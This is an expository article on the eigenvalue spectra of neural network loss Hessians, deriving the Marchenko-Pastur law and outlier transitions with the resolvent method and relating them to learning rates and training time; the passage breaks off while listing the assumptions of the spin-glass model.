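# The eigenvalues of neural network loss Hessians: random matrix theory, the resolvent method and measured spectra

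## The loss Hessian and what its eigenvalues say

Training a neural network means adjusting its parameters to make a measure of error, the loss, small. The Hessian of the loss is the matrix of its second derivatives with respect to the parameters. Its eigenvalues give the curvature of the loss in different directions, which determines how large a step a training algorithm can take without diverging and how many steps it needs.

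Large networks have too many parameters for anyone to write the loss Hessian down. Random matrix theory, which goes back to John Wishart in statistics and Eugene Wigner in physics, predicts how the eigenvalues of a large matrix with random entries are distributed. Most of these predictions come from the resolvent, a matrix inverse that depends on a complex number. How well the predictions fit the Hessians of actual networks varies a good deal.

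### The loss, its gradient and its Hessian

Write $\theta$ for the vector of $p$ parameters, $(x_i, y_i)$ for the $n$ training examples, and $f(\theta, x)$ for the network's output on input $x$. The loss is an average of penalties,

$$L(\theta) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell\big(f(\theta, x_i), y_i\big),$$

where $\ell$ might be half the squared error, $\tfrac12 (f-y)^2$. The gradient $\nabla L$ is the vector of the $p$ first derivatives. Gradient descent, the simplest training algorithm, repeats the update $\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta \nabla L(\theta)$, and the step size $\eta$ is the learning rate. The Hessian $H$ is the $p \times p$ matrix with entries $\partial^2 L / \partial\theta_j \partial\theta_k$. Because $H$ is symmetric, it has $p$ real eigenvalues $\lambda_i$, with perpendicular eigenvectors $v_i$ of length one.

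Two parameters are enough to see most of what matters. Take a network that multiplies its input by a weight $a$ and then by a weight $b$, with a single training example whose input and target both equal 1. Then

$$L = \tfrac12 (ab-1)^2, \qquad \nabla L = (ab-1)\begin{pmatrix} b \\ a \end{pmatrix}, \qquad H = \begin{pmatrix} b^2 & 2ab-1 \\ 2ab-1 & a^2 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The loss is zero along the hyperbola $ab = 1$. At $(1,1)$ every entry of $H$ equals 1, so the eigenvalues are 2, with eigenvector $(1,1)/\sqrt2$, and 0, with eigenvector $(1,-1)/\sqrt2$. Raising both weights together changes the product $ab$ and increases the loss, while raising one and lowering the other by the same amount leaves the product unchanged to first order.

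At $(2, \tfrac12)$ the network computes the same function, but the eigenvalues are 4.25 and 0. The largest eigenvalue of the Hessian is called the sharpness, and at any minimum of this loss it equals $a^2 + b^2$. It therefore grows without limit along the hyperbola, as *Product-Stability* (2026) points out for losses that depend on the product of two parameters. Two parameter settings that compute the same function can thus have very different sharpness.

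### Minima, saddles and the way down

Near any point the loss is approximately a quadratic function of the displacement $\delta$:

$$L(\theta + \delta) \approx L(\theta) + \nabla L(\theta)^\top \delta + \tfrac12 \sum_{i=1}^{p} \lambda_i c_i^2, \qquad c_i = v_i^\top \delta.$$

At a critical point the gradient is zero, so only the sum over eigenvalues remains. If all the eigenvalues are positive, the point is a local minimum. If some are negative and others positive, it is a saddle, and the loss falls along the eigenvectors with negative eigenvalues. The index of a critical point is the fraction of its eigenvalues that are negative. Some works, such as *Empirical Analysis of the Hessian of Over-Parametrized Neural Networks* (Sagun, Evci and colleagues, 2017), use "index" for the number of negative eigenvalues instead. The two-weight network has a saddle at the origin, with eigenvalue $-1$ along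 $(1,1)/\sqrt2$ and eigenvalue $+1$ along $(1,-1)/\sqrt2$, so its index is one half.

Gradient descent leaves saddles, but it can do so slowly. Each step changes the component $c_i$ by $-\eta\lambda_i c_i$, so components with positive curvature shrink and those with negative curvature grow. Dauphin, Gulcehre and colleagues (2014) explain in *Identifying and attacking the saddle point problem in high-dimensional non-convex optimization* that the problem is the size of the step. With a learning rate of 0.1, a small displacement along an eigenvector with eigenvalue $-1$ grows by 10% a step and needs 73 steps to grow a thousandfold. With an eigenvalue of $-0.01$, the same growth takes about 6,900 steps, during which the loss hardly changes and the saddle looks like a minimum. Newton's method divides each component of the gradient by its eigenvalue, which removes the slowness but reverses the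 direction wherever the eigenvalue is negative, so the method moves straight toward the saddle.

### The largest stable learning rate

Suppose now that the loss is exactly quadratic with a minimum at $\theta^*$, and let $c_i$ be the distance from $\theta^*$ along $v_i$. One step of gradient descent multiplies it by $1 - \eta\lambda_i$, and $t$ steps multiply it by $(1-\eta\lambda_i)^t$. The distance shrinks only if this factor lies strictly between $-1$ and $1$. With all eigenvalues positive, that requires

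$$\eta < \frac{2}{\lambda_{\max}},$$

or, in words, a learning rate below 2 divided by the sharpness. Cohen, Kaur and colleagues (2021), in *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability*, illustrate it with eigenvalues 20 and 1, for which the limit is 0.1. At a learning rate of 0.09 the factor in the steep direction is $-0.8$: each step overshoots the minimum, but by less than the one before. At 0.11 it is $-1.2$ and the overshoots grow. The shallow direction converges quietly in both runs, which doesn't help, since one unstable direction is enough to ruin the whole run. Momentum, a variant of gradient descent that carries over a fraction $\beta$ of the previous step, raises the limit to $(2+2\beta)/\lambda_{\max}$ in its standard form, so at most doubles it.

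Cohen and colleagues found that the limit holds closely for networks, even though a network's loss is not quadratic. When they trained networks by gradient descent on the full training set, the sharpness rose until it reached $2/\eta$ (200, for a learning rate of 0.01) and then stayed at or slightly above that value. From then on, the loss went up and down over short stretches but still fell over long ones, whereas on a true quadratic the run would diverge. They named this regime the edge of stability. When they took steps so small that the limit never came into play, the sharpness of one image classifier climbed from 6.3 to 2227.6.

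### Training time and the ratio of eigenvalues

The steepest direction caps the learning rate, and every other direction has to live with the cap. In a direction with a small eigenvalue the factor $1-\eta\lambda_i$ is close to 1 and the error barely shrinks. What counts is the condition number $\kappa = \lambda_{\max}/\lambda_{\min}$. Goh (2017), in *Why Momentum Really Works*, works out that the best learning rate is $2/(\lambda_{\min}+\lambda_{\max})$, and that each step then multiplies the slowest errors by

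$$\frac{\kappa - 1}{\kappa + 1}.$$

For eigenvalues 0.01, 0.1 and 1, the condition number is 100 and each step multiplies the slowest-shrinking error by about 0.98, so reducing that error to a thousandth of its initial size takes 346 steps. A condition number of 10 would require 35 steps, and one of 10,000 about 34,500, so the number of steps is nearly proportional to the condition number. This calculation leaves out eigenvalues that are exactly zero, because a quadratic loss with a minimum is flat in those directions and there is no error to remove.

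The ratio describes only the worst case, though. An error $c_i$ adds only $\tfrac12\lambda_i c_i^2$ to the loss, so a slow direction may hardly matter unless the error along it is large or many directions are equally slow. Predicting how the loss changes during training requires knowing how many eigenvalues there are of each size.

### Splitting the Hessian in two

The chain rule shows where the eigenvalues come from. For one example and a network with a single output, the gradient of the penalty is $\ell'(f)\,\nabla f$. Differentiating this product once more gives two terms, and averaging over the examples gives

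$$H = \underbrace{\frac1n \sum_{i=1}^n \ell_i''\, \nabla f_i \nabla f_i^\top}_{\text{Gauss-Newton matrix } G} \; + \; \underbrace{\frac1n \sum_{i=1}^n \ell_i'\, \nabla^2 f_i}_{\text{residual part } R}.$$

The usual penalties are convex in the output, which makes $\ell''$ non-negative, and so $G$ has no negative eigenvalues. Any negative curvature in $H$ has to come from $R$, a point that *Inter-Layer Hessian Analysis of Neural Networks with DAG Architectures* (2026) makes as a warning about using $G$ alone. Sagun and colleagues draw a second consequence. $G$ is a sum of $n$ matrices of rank one, so a network with more parameters than examples has at least $p - n$ zero eigenvalues in $G$. (With $k$ outputs, each example contributes rank up to $k$.)

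In the two-weight network $\nabla f = (b, a)$, and the split reads

$$G = \begin{pmatrix} b^2 & ab \\ ab & a^2 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad R = (ab-1)\begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 \\ 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}.$$

On the hyperbola of minima $R$ vanishes and $G$ is the whole Hessian. At the saddle it is the other way round.

Each term of $R$ is an error signal times a second derivative of the output, so the term is small if either factor is small. For squared error averaged over the examples, a bound in *Stochastic and Noisy Oracles in Smooth Continuous Optimization* (2026) implies that the norm of $H - G$ is at most the mean absolute error times the largest norm of any $\nabla^2 f_i$. A network that fits its training data closely therefore has a small $R$. So does a very wide network, whatever its errors, because such networks behave almost like linear models during training. *Theoretical characterisation of the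 Gauss-Newton conditioning in Neural Networks* (2024) relies on both facts. In linear regression $R$ is exactly zero. Sagun and colleagues suggest that the terms could also cancel on average because errors and second derivatives are uncorrelated, but they assume this about trained networks and do not prove it.

Researchers commonly drop $R$ altogether. *Neglected Hessian component explains mysteries in Sharpness regularization* (2024) objects that $R$ is the only part of the Hessian that contains second derivatives of the network itself, so methods that use curvature can go wrong without it. The effect of dropping $R$ seems to depend on the stage of training. In *A Defense of the Quadratic Model*, Meterez, Nair and colleagues (2026) trained a language model with 150 million parameters and, at checkpoints during training, replaced the loss with a quadratic whose curvature was $G$. In runs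 with a batch size of 64, the quadratic started halfway through training failed to predict the true decrease in loss to within 10% for any measurable stretch. The quadratic started nine tenths of the way through predicted it to within 10% for another 8.4% of the training budget.

### Bulk and outliers

*Hessian Spectral Analysis at Foundation Model Scale* (2026) deals with a language model of 120 billion parameters, whose Hessian has more than $10^{22}$ entries. No computer could store them. Multiplying the Hessian by a single vector is affordable, however, and from such products one can estimate the spectral density,

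$$\mu_H = \frac1p \sum_{i=1}^p \delta_{\lambda_i},$$

which puts a weight of $1/p$ at each eigenvalue. The weight it gives to an interval is the share of eigenvalues that lie there.

As the matrix grows, most eigenvalues usually come to densely fill one or a few intervals, forming the bulk. An outlier is an eigenvalue that stays separated from the bulk however large the matrix becomes. A handful of outliers have almost no weight in the density but can still dominate training. *Second Order Properties of Error Surfaces* (Le Cun, Kanter and Solla, 1990) analyzes a linear model whose $p$ inputs are independent with mean $m$ and variance $v$. With unlimited data, its Hessian has one eigenvalue equal to $pm^2 + v$, and all the others equal $v$. For 1,000 inputs with mean 0.5 and variance 1, one eigenvalue is 251 and the other 999 are 1. The outlier cuts the largest stable learning rate from 2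 to about 0.008. Subtracting the mean from every input removes the outlier.

### What is random, and which limit to take

A Hessian computed on given data at given weights is a fixed matrix, but the data and the weights can both be random. The training examples are a sample, and another sample from the same source would give a different Hessian. The initial weights are drawn at random. During training, most algorithms compute each step on a mini-batch, a small random subset of the examples. *Universal characteristics of deep neural network loss surfaces from random matrix theory* (2022) models the loss on a batch as the true loss plus a random function whose scale depends on the batch size.

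Most theorems require the weights and the data to be independent, but trained weights depend on the data. One way around this is to model the Hessian directly as a random matrix and test that assumption, preferably beforehand. Baskerville (2023), in *Random matrix theory and the loss surfaces of neural networks*, tested it first. He found the spacings characteristic of random-matrix eigenvalues in the Hessians of real networks, then built his models on that finding.

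Exact formulas appear only in the limit of infinite size, and the result depends on how that limit is taken. Classical statistics holds the number of dimensions $p$ fixed and lets the number of samples $n$ grow. For independent inputs with mean zero and variance one, the sample covariance matrix, which is the Hessian of linear regression, then converges to the identity, and every eigenvalue tends to 1. Liao and Mahoney (2025), in *Random Matrix Theory for Deep Learning*, contrast this with the proportional limit, in which $p$ and $n$ go to infinity together with the dimension ratio $c = p/n$ fixed. Each entry of the sample covariance is still off by only about $1/\sqrt n$, but every row has $p$ entries, and their combined effect on the eigenvalues is of order $\sqrt{p/n}$, which does not shrink. With four samples per dimension, the eigenvalues fill the interval from 0.25 to 2.25, and the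 condition number is 9 instead of the classical value of 1.

The matrix itself therefore does not converge, but Liao and Mahoney stress that averages over its eigenvalues approach fixed values as it grows. This is why a formula for the spectral density can exist. The proportional limit is also the natural one for networks, whose parameters often outnumber their training examples. Sending $n$ alone to infinity would erase the spread of the eigenvalues, and sending $p$ alone to infinity would make almost all of them zero.

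Le Cun and colleagues compared the eigenvalue density in the infinite-size limit with simulated matrices and found the effects of finite size already negligible at 200 inputs. Their inputs were independent, however, and they cautioned that correlated inputs might produce quite a different spectrum.

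## Linear regression: computing a Hessian spectrum with the resolvent

Linear regression is simple enough to work out completely, and most of the method carries over to harder models. The model predicts a target $y_i$ from a vector $x_i$ of $p$ inputs by the weighted sum $w^\top x_i$. With half the squared error as the penalty, the loss and its Hessian are

$$L(w) = \frac{1}{2n}\sum_{i=1}^n (w^\top x_i - y_i)^2, \qquad H = \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n x_i x_i^\top.$$

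The prediction is linear in the weights, so the residual part is zero. If the inputs have mean zero, $H$ is their sample covariance matrix. It depends only on the inputs, so the curvature is the same for all weights and targets. *Hessian Eigenspectra of More Realistic Nonlinear Models* (Liao and Mahoney, 2021) shows that many nonlinear models have a Hessian of almost the same form, except that each sample's term is multiplied by a factor that comes from the loss.

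Suppose for now that the inputs are independent, with mean zero and variance one. We want to compute how far sampling spreads the eigenvalues around 1 when $n$ is at most a few times $p$.

### From the resolvent to the spectral density

The eigenvalues of $H$ are the roots of a polynomial of degree $p$, and no general formula gives such roots. The resolvent method works with an inverse instead,

$$Q(z) = (H - zI)^{-1} = \sum_{i=1}^p \frac{v_i v_i^\top}{\lambda_i - z},$$

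where $z$ is any complex number that is not an eigenvalue. Its trace, divided by $p$, is the Stieltjes transform of the spectral density:

$$m(z) = \frac1p \operatorname{tr} Q(z) = \frac1p\sum_{i=1}^p \frac{1}{\lambda_i - z}.$$

Each eigenvalue contributes one fraction to $m$, whose denominator is zero when $z$ equals that eigenvalue. So $m$ has a pole at every eigenvalue and nowhere else. For the two-weight network at $(1,1)$, with eigenvalues 2 and 0, $m(z) = \tfrac12\big(\tfrac{1}{2-z} - \tfrac1z\big)$.

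On the real axis, a function with thousands of poles packed closely together is not much use. Slightly above the axis, at $z = x + i\varepsilon$, it behaves well. The imaginary part of a single fraction there is

$$\operatorname{Im}\frac{1}{\lambda - x - i\varepsilon} = \frac{\varepsilon}{(\lambda - x)^2 + \varepsilon^2},$$

which, as a function of $x$, is a bump centered at $\lambda$ with a width of about $\varepsilon$ and an area of $\pi$. Dividing $\operatorname{Im} m$ by $\pi$ therefore gives the spectral density, slightly blurred. In the two-weight example with $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the blurred density is about 1.6 at $x = 2$ and 0.03 at $x = 1$, halfway between the eigenvalues. Letting $\varepsilon$ go to zero removes the blur and gives the inversion formula, which Couillet and Liao (2023), in *Random Matrix Methods for Machine Learning*, prove along with a companion formula for a single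 point that carries positive weight:

$$f(x) = \frac1\pi \lim_{\varepsilon\to0} \operatorname{Im} m(x+i\varepsilon), \qquad \mu(\{x\}) = \lim_{\varepsilon\to0} -i\varepsilon\, m(x+i\varepsilon).$$

We get a smooth density only if we let the matrix size go to infinity before $\varepsilon$ goes to zero. For a matrix of fixed size, shrinking $\varepsilon$ gives back the separate eigenvalues.

The trace of the resolvent depends only on the eigenvalues, but the resolvent itself also depends on the eigenvectors. For a fixed unit vector $u$, $u^\top Q(z) u$ is the sum of $(u^\top v_i)^2/(\lambda_i - z)$. Its poles are at the eigenvalues, and the size of the residue at each pole measures how much of $u$ lies along the corresponding eigenvector.

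### Leaving out one sample

What the method needs next is an equation for $m$ that no longer contains the random matrix. By definition $(H - zI)Q = I$, so $HQ = I + zQ$. Taking traces, dividing by $p$ and writing $H$ as a sum over samples gives

$$1 + z\,m(z) = \frac1p \operatorname{tr}(HQ) = \frac1p\sum_{i=1}^n \frac1n x_i^\top Q x_i.$$

We now need to estimate the quadratic forms $x_i^\top Q x_i$. The standard tool is what Couillet and Liao call the trace lemma. If $x$ has independent entries with mean zero and variance one, and $A$ is a matrix that does not depend on $x$, then the average of $x^\top A x$ is $\operatorname{tr} A$, because the cross terms average to zero. As long as the norm of $A$ stays bounded, the variance of $x^\top A x / p$ is of order $1/p$, so when the dimension $p$ is large, the value of $x^\top A x / p$ for a single draw of $x$ is close to its average, $\operatorname{tr}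 A / p$.

The lemma does not apply yet, because $Q$ depends on every sample, $x_i$ included. So leave that sample out. Let $Q_{-i}$ be the resolvent of $H$ without the term $x_i x_i^\top/n$. The Sherman-Morrison formula, which gives the inverse of a matrix after the addition of a rank-one term, then yields

$$\frac1n x_i^\top Q x_i = \frac{a_i}{1 + a_i}, \qquad a_i = \frac1n x_i^\top Q_{-i}\, x_i.$$

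Now $x_i$ and $Q_{-i}$ are independent, and the lemma gives $a_i \approx \frac1n \operatorname{tr} Q_{-i}$. Putting the sample back changes this trace by at most $1/|\operatorname{Im} z|$, however long the vector $x_i$ is. That is negligible next to a trace of order $p$, so $a_i \approx \frac1n \operatorname{tr} Q = c\,m(z)$ for every sample. The sum has $n$ nearly identical terms, and

$$1 + zm = \frac np\cdot\frac{cm}{1+cm} = \frac{m}{1+cm}.$$

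Solving for the $m$ in the numerator gives the self-consistent equation

$$m = \frac{1}{\dfrac{1}{1+cm} - z}, \qquad\text{or}\qquad c z m^2 + (z + c - 1)\,m + 1 = 0.$$

If we ignore the dependence of $Q$ on each sample and apply the trace lemma directly to $Q$, the factor $1+cm$ disappears and the equation becomes $1 + zm = m$. Its solution, $m = 1/(1-z)$, corresponds to a spectrum with every eigenvalue at 1, which is the classical result for unlimited data. The entire spread of the eigenvalues therefore comes from the small influence that each sample has on the matrix it helps to form.

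The result predates this derivation, which Couillet and Liao credit essentially to Bai and Silverstein. Marchenko and Pastur (1967), in *Distribution of Eigenvalues for Some Sets of Random Matrices*, added the rank-one terms one at a time and tracked how the trace of the resolvent changed. In the limit, this gave them a partial differential equation whose time variable is the fraction of terms already added. Their version also allowed each term to have its own random weight.

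### The Marchenko-Pastur law

The equation for $m$ is quadratic, so its solutions are

$$m(z) = \frac{1 - c - z \pm \sqrt{(z - E_-)(z - E_+)}}{2cz}, \qquad E_\pm = (1 \pm \sqrt c)^2.$$

Only one of them has a positive imaginary part above the real axis, as a Stieltjes transform must. When $z$ comes down to a real number $x$ between $E_-$ and $E_+$, the product under the root is negative and $m$ keeps an imaginary part. Elsewhere on the axis, away from zero, $m$ is real and the density vanishes. The inversion formula then gives the Marchenko-Pastur law,

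$$f(x) = \frac{\sqrt{(E_+ - x)(x - E_-)}}{2\pi c\,x} \quad\text{for } E_- \le x \le E_+,$$

with an additional weight of $1 - 1/c$ at exactly zero if $c > 1$. This weight is the share of the $p - n$ eigenvalues that must vanish when parameters outnumber samples.

Most models lead to an equation for $m$ that nobody can solve in closed form. Marchenko and Pastur therefore gave a rule that finds the edges without solving it. Outside the spectrum, $m$ is real and increases with $z$, so one can turn the relation around and write $z$ as a function of $m$:

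$$z = \frac{1}{1+cm} - \frac1m.$$

The edges lie where this function stops increasing. Setting its derivative $1/m^2 - c/(1+cm)^2$ to zero gives $m = -1/(c + \sqrt c)$ at the upper edge, and substituting this into the function gives $z = (1+\sqrt c)^2$. The value of $m$ is finite at the edge, which will matter for outliers.

Couillet and Liao compared the law with the eigenvalues of a simulated matrix with 500 dimensions and 50,000 samples. The two agree closely. Even with a hundred samples per dimension, the predicted eigenvalues range from 0.81 to 1.21. They conclude that random matrix formulas are still much more accurate than classical statistics at this ratio, where many people would trust the classical results.

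### Learning rate and training time

The edges determine how fast gradient descent can go. The largest stable learning rate is $2/(1+\sqrt c)^2$. The factor $(\kappa-1)/(\kappa+1)$, by which each step at the best learning rate multiplies the slowest-shrinking error, simplifies for the nonzero eigenvalues of the Marchenko-Pastur law to

$$\frac{2\sqrt c}{1+c}.$$

| Dimension ratio $c$ | Bulk | Eigenvalues at zero | Largest stable learning rate | Steps to shrink every error a thousandfold |
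|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.81 to 1.21 | none | 1.65 | 5 |
| 0.25 | 0.25 to 2.25 | none | 0.89 | 31 |
| 1 | 0 to 4 | none | 0.50 | no limit as $p$ grows |
| 4 | 1 to 9 | three quarters | 0.22 | 31, in the directions that are not flat |

With unlimited data, a single step with a learning rate of 1 would reach the minimum. At $c = 1/4$, or four samples per dimension, it takes 31 steps to shrink every error a thousandfold. The inputs are distributed the same way in every direction, so the steep and shallow directions come from random variation in the sample, and a fresh sample would have different ones.

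With $c = 4$ there are four weights for every sample. Three quarters of the eigenvalues are zero, and the minima form a flat set with three quarters as many dimensions as there are weights. Every gradient is a combination of the inputs $x_i$, so gradient descent never moves along these flat directions, and the components of the weights along them keep their initial values. The remaining eigenvalues run from 1 to 9, so the ratio of the largest to the smallest is the same as at $c = 1/4$. The matrix $X$ has the samples as columns, and $XX^\top$ and $X^\top X$ have the same nonzero eigenvalues, so exchanging $p$ and $n$ changes only the scale of the nonzero spectrum, here by a factor of 4. Gradient descent therefore needs the same number of steps as at $c = 1/4$, but with a step size four times smaller.

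The worst case lies in between, at $c = 1$. The lower edge reaches zero and the density near it grows like $1/(\pi\sqrt x)$, so about 6% of the eigenvalues are below 0.01. Here the density tells more than the edges do. If the initial error is spread evenly over the eigenvectors, the excess loss after a long time $t$ of small steps is proportional to

$$\int_0^\infty \lambda\, e^{-2\lambda t}\,\frac{d\lambda}{\pi\sqrt\lambda} \;\propto\; t^{-3/2}.$$

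Reducing the excess loss by another factor of a thousand therefore takes a hundred times as long. At $c = 1/4$, where the smallest eigenvalue is well above zero, the loss decays exponentially, so each further thousandfold reduction takes the same number of steps.

Small eigenvalues also increase prediction error. For targets with noise of variance $\sigma^2$, a formula in Liao and Mahoney's 2025 survey implies that the fully trained model's error on new inputs, beyond the noise, is $\sigma^2 c\,m(0)$. For $c < 1$, setting $z = 0$ in the quadratic equation gives $m(0) = 1/(1-c)$, so this error is $\sigma^2 c/(1-c)$, whereas classical statistics gives $\sigma^2 c$. At $c = 0.9$, the first is ten times the second.

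### A signal direction in the inputs

Independent inputs produce a bulk and no outliers. To get an outlier, give the inputs more variance in one direction. Let $u$ be a unit vector and let the covariance be

$$C = I + \theta\, u u^\top,$$

where the number $\theta > 0$ (no relation to the parameter vector) is the strength of the signal. With unlimited data the Hessian would have one eigenvalue at $1 + \theta$ and all the others at 1. Whether the outlier survives sampling depends on the ratio of dimensions to samples.

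The new Hessian is $H = C^{1/2} H_0 C^{1/2}$, where $H_0$ is the Hessian for independent inputs and $Q_0$ its resolvent. A number $\lambda$ is an eigenvalue of $H$ when $\det(H - \lambda I) = 0$. Pulling out the factors $C^{1/2}$ turns this into $\det(H_0 - \lambda C^{-1}) = 0$. Since $C^{-1} = I - \frac{\theta}{1+\theta} uu^\top$, the condition for an eigenvalue outside the spectrum of $H_0$ is

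$$\det\!\Big(I + \tfrac{\lambda\theta}{1+\theta}\, Q_0(\lambda)\, u u^\top\Big) = 1 + \frac{\lambda\theta}{1+\theta}\, u^\top Q_0(\lambda)\, u = 0.$$

A $p \times p$ determinant reduces to the middle expression because $\det(I + AB) = \det(I + BA)$ even when $A$ and $B$ are not square. With $r$ signal directions, the same identity leaves an $r \times r$ determinant. Benaych-Georges and Nadakuditi (2009), in *The eigenvalues and eigenvectors of finite, low rank perturbations*, built a general theory on this reduction. It covers any bulk and any fixed number of signal directions, provided those directions have no special relation to the eigenvectors of the bulk. The transforms they use are closely related to $m$ and are also used to find the spectra of sums of two full-rank matrices with unrelated eigenvectors.

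For large $p$ the quadratic form $u^\top Q_0 u$ approaches $m(\lambda)$, because $u$ is spread evenly over the eigenvectors of $H_0$. The condition becomes $1 + \lambda m = -1/\theta$. But the leave-one-out argument already gave $1 + \lambda m = m/(1+cm)$, and equating the two yields

$$m(\lambda) = -\frac{1}{\theta + c}.$$

Inserting this into the formula for $z$ as a function of $m$ gives the location of the outlier:

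$$\lambda = (1+\theta)\Big(1 + \frac c\theta\Big).$$

There is a catch. Above the bulk, $m$ takes only the values between $-1/(c+\sqrt c)$, reached at the upper edge, and zero, approached at infinity. The required value lies in this range only if

$$\theta > \sqrt c.$$

For a weaker signal the equation has no solution, and the largest eigenvalue stays at the edge of the bulk. This is the BBP transition, named after Baik, Ben Arous and Péché, who proved it in *Phase transition of the largest eigenvalue for non-null complex sample covariance matrices* (2005) for complex Gaussian data with at least as many samples as dimensions. They conjectured the same threshold for real data.

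Baik and colleagues obtained the threshold from a long calculation and wrote that "we do not have an intuitive reason yet". Benaych-Georges and Nadakuditi explained it by the shape of the bulk. The density falls to zero like a square root at the edge, which keeps $m$ finite there. If the density stopped abruptly, $m$ would be infinite at the edge, the equation would always have a solution, and even the weakest signal would produce an outlier.

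With four samples per dimension, the threshold is 0.5. A signal of strength 1 exceeds it and produces an eigenvalue at $2 \times 1.25 = 2.5$, above both the edge of the bulk at 2.25 and the true covariance's eigenvalue of 2. A signal of strength 0.4 does not shift the largest eigenvalue. The threshold corresponds to $n = p/\theta^2$ samples, so detecting this signal takes more than 6.25 samples per dimension. With 16 samples per dimension, the bulk ends at 1.56 and the signal produces an eigenvalue at 1.62.

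At $c = 1/4$, a signal of strength 1 only lowers the largest stable learning rate from 0.89 to 0.80. At a strength of 10, the outlier is at about 11.3, the largest stable learning rate is 0.18, and the slowest errors take 156 steps instead of 31 to shrink a thousandfold. A nonzero input mean has the same effect. The eigenvalue of 251 that Le Cun and colleagues calculated for unlimited data corresponds to $\theta = 250$. Sampling barely changes strong outliers, so with four samples per dimension the formula still gives 251.25.

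### How well the outlier's eigenvector matches the signal

The eigenvector $v$ of the outlier follows from the same manipulations. It is proportional to $C^{-1/2} Q_0(\lambda)\,u$. Taking its inner product with $u$, normalizing and using the fact that $u^\top Q_0(\lambda)^2 u$ approaches the derivative $m'(\lambda)$ gives

$$(u^\top v)^2 = \frac{m^2}{(1+\theta)\,m' - \theta m^2}.$$

Differentiating the relation between $z$ and $m$ shows that $m'/m^2 = 1/(1 - c/\theta^2)$ at the outlier, and the expression reduces to

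$$(u^\top v)^2 = \frac{1 - c/\theta^2}{1 + c/\theta} \quad\text{for } \theta > \sqrt c.$$

For $c = 1/4$ and $\theta = 1$, the squared overlap is $0.75/1.25 = 0.6$. The steepest direction of the loss is therefore 39 degrees from the true signal, and 40% of its squared length is sampling noise. At $\theta = 10$ the squared overlap is 0.97. At the threshold, where the eigenvalue joins the bulk, the squared overlap falls to zero and the eigenvector no longer carries information about $u$.

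The transition is less abrupt in finite matrices. Couillet and Liao simulated dimensions 128 and 512 with three samples per dimension, averaging over 200 runs. They warn that some overlap remains below the threshold unless the matrices are extremely large. The position of the largest eigenvalue is more reliable. Without an outlier, it differs from the edge by order $n^{-2/3}$. For 1,000 dimensions and 4,000 samples this is roughly 0.01, so an eigenvalue at 2.5 could not be mistaken for part of a bulk ending at 2.25. Above the threshold the fluctuations are larger, of order $n^{-1/2}$, and they are Gaussian for a single outlier.

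### Deterministic equivalents

Two different approximations have carried the calculation. The trace of the resolvent led to the bulk, and the quadratic form $u^\top Q_0 u$ led to the outlier. In both, the random matrix $Q_0(z)$ behaved like the fixed matrix $m(z)I$. A deterministic equivalent of a random matrix $Q$ is a non-random matrix $\bar Q$ for which

$$\frac1p\operatorname{tr} A(Q - \bar Q) \to 0 \quad\text{and}\quad a^\top (Q - \bar Q)\, b \to 0$$

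as the dimensions grow, for any fixed choice of a matrix $A$ and vectors $a$ and $b$ of bounded norm.

The two matrices are still not close to each other. At $c = 1/4$ and $z = -1$, the eigenvalues of $Q_0$ range from 0.31 to 0.80, while those of $\bar Q$ all equal 0.53. The two agree only in averages and along directions chosen independently of the data. The eigenvectors of $H_0$ depend on the data, so the quadratic form of $Q_0$ along one of them will generally not be 0.53.

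The advantage over the bare density shows when the inputs are correlated, the situation about which Le Cun and colleagues had warned. For a general covariance $C$, Liao and Mahoney's survey gives

$$\bar Q(z) = \Big(\frac{C}{1 + s(z)} - zI\Big)^{-1}, \qquad s(z) = \frac1n \operatorname{tr}\big(C\,\bar Q(z)\big).$$

The number $s(z)$ takes the place of $cm(z)$, and the two coincide when $C = I$. In general it must be computed numerically, but it is a single unknown for each $z$, whatever the size of the matrix. Suppose half the directions have variance 1, half have variance 10, and there are four samples per dimension. The edge rule then gives two separate bulks, from 0.33 to 1.63 and from 4.33 to 18.5. The Hessian's condition number is about 55, compared with 10 for the true covariance. Correlated inputs can thus split the bulk into several pieces without any outlier, so a gap in a measured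 spectrum is not by itself evidence of a low-rank signal.

### What universality lets one drop

The derivations used only the mean and variance of the inputs and enough independence for the trace lemma. The limiting spectrum therefore doesn't depend on the rest of the input distribution, a property called universality. For example, inputs that are $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability give the same limiting spectrum as Gaussian ones. Marchenko and Pastur required only a finite fourth moment, and Couillet and Liao note that the entries need not have identical distributions. For a general covariance, Liao and Mahoney assume that the samples are $C^{1/2}$ times vectors of independent entries with light tails. Under that assumption, only the first two moments affect the limiting spectrum.

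Independence is harder to give up, because inputs that are uncorrelated but dependent can produce a different spectrum. Suppose that each sample is entirely zero with probability one half, and is otherwise a vector of independent standard inputs multiplied by $\sqrt2$. Every input still has mean zero and variance one, and no two inputs are correlated, so the covariance is still the identity. But half the samples contribute nothing, so the Hessian is the same as half as many ordinary samples would give. With four samples per dimension, the bulk then runs from 0.09 to 2.91 instead of from 0.25 to 2.25, and the condition number rises from 9 to about 34.

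## Critical points in two random models: the spin glass and the one-hidden-layer network

The loss of linear regression has the same Hessian everywhere, and all its critical points are global minima. A network with hidden layers also has saddles and may have local minima with a high loss. The index of a critical point is the share of the Hessian's eigenvalues that are negative there. How much the saddles and high minima hinder training depends on how the index varies with the loss. Two random models give this relation explicitly. One replaces the whole loss with a random polynomial that physicists call a spin glass. The other keeps the split of the Hessian into a Gauss-Newton matrix and a residual part, and replaces each with a random matrix.

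### From a ReLU network to a spin glass

Choromanska, Henaff and colleagues (2015), in *The Loss Surfaces of Multilayer Networks*, start from a fully connected network of rectified linear units, or ReLUs. A ReLU outputs $\max(0,x)$, so it either passes its input on unchanged or blocks it. The network's output is therefore a sum over all paths that lead from an input to the output:

$$Y = q\sum_{i}\sum_{j} X_{ij}\,A_{ij}\prod_{k=1}^{d} w_{ij}^{(k)}.$$

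Here $d$ is the number of weight layers and $q$ is a normalizing constant. The index $j$ runs over the paths that begin at input $i$, and $X_{ij}$ is the value of that input. The factor $A_{ij}$ is 1 if every unit on the path is active and 0 otherwise. A network with 100 inputs, two hidden layers of 100 units and one output has 20,100 weights but a million paths. As long as the same units stay active, $Y$ is a polynomial of degree $d$ in the weights.

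To turn this polynomial into one that mathematicians had already analyzed, Choromanska and her co-authors assume a good deal:

- The $X_{ij}$ are independent standard Gaussian variables, one for each path. In the example, 100 inputs would have to supply a million independent numbers.
- Every path is active with the same probability, independently of the inputs.
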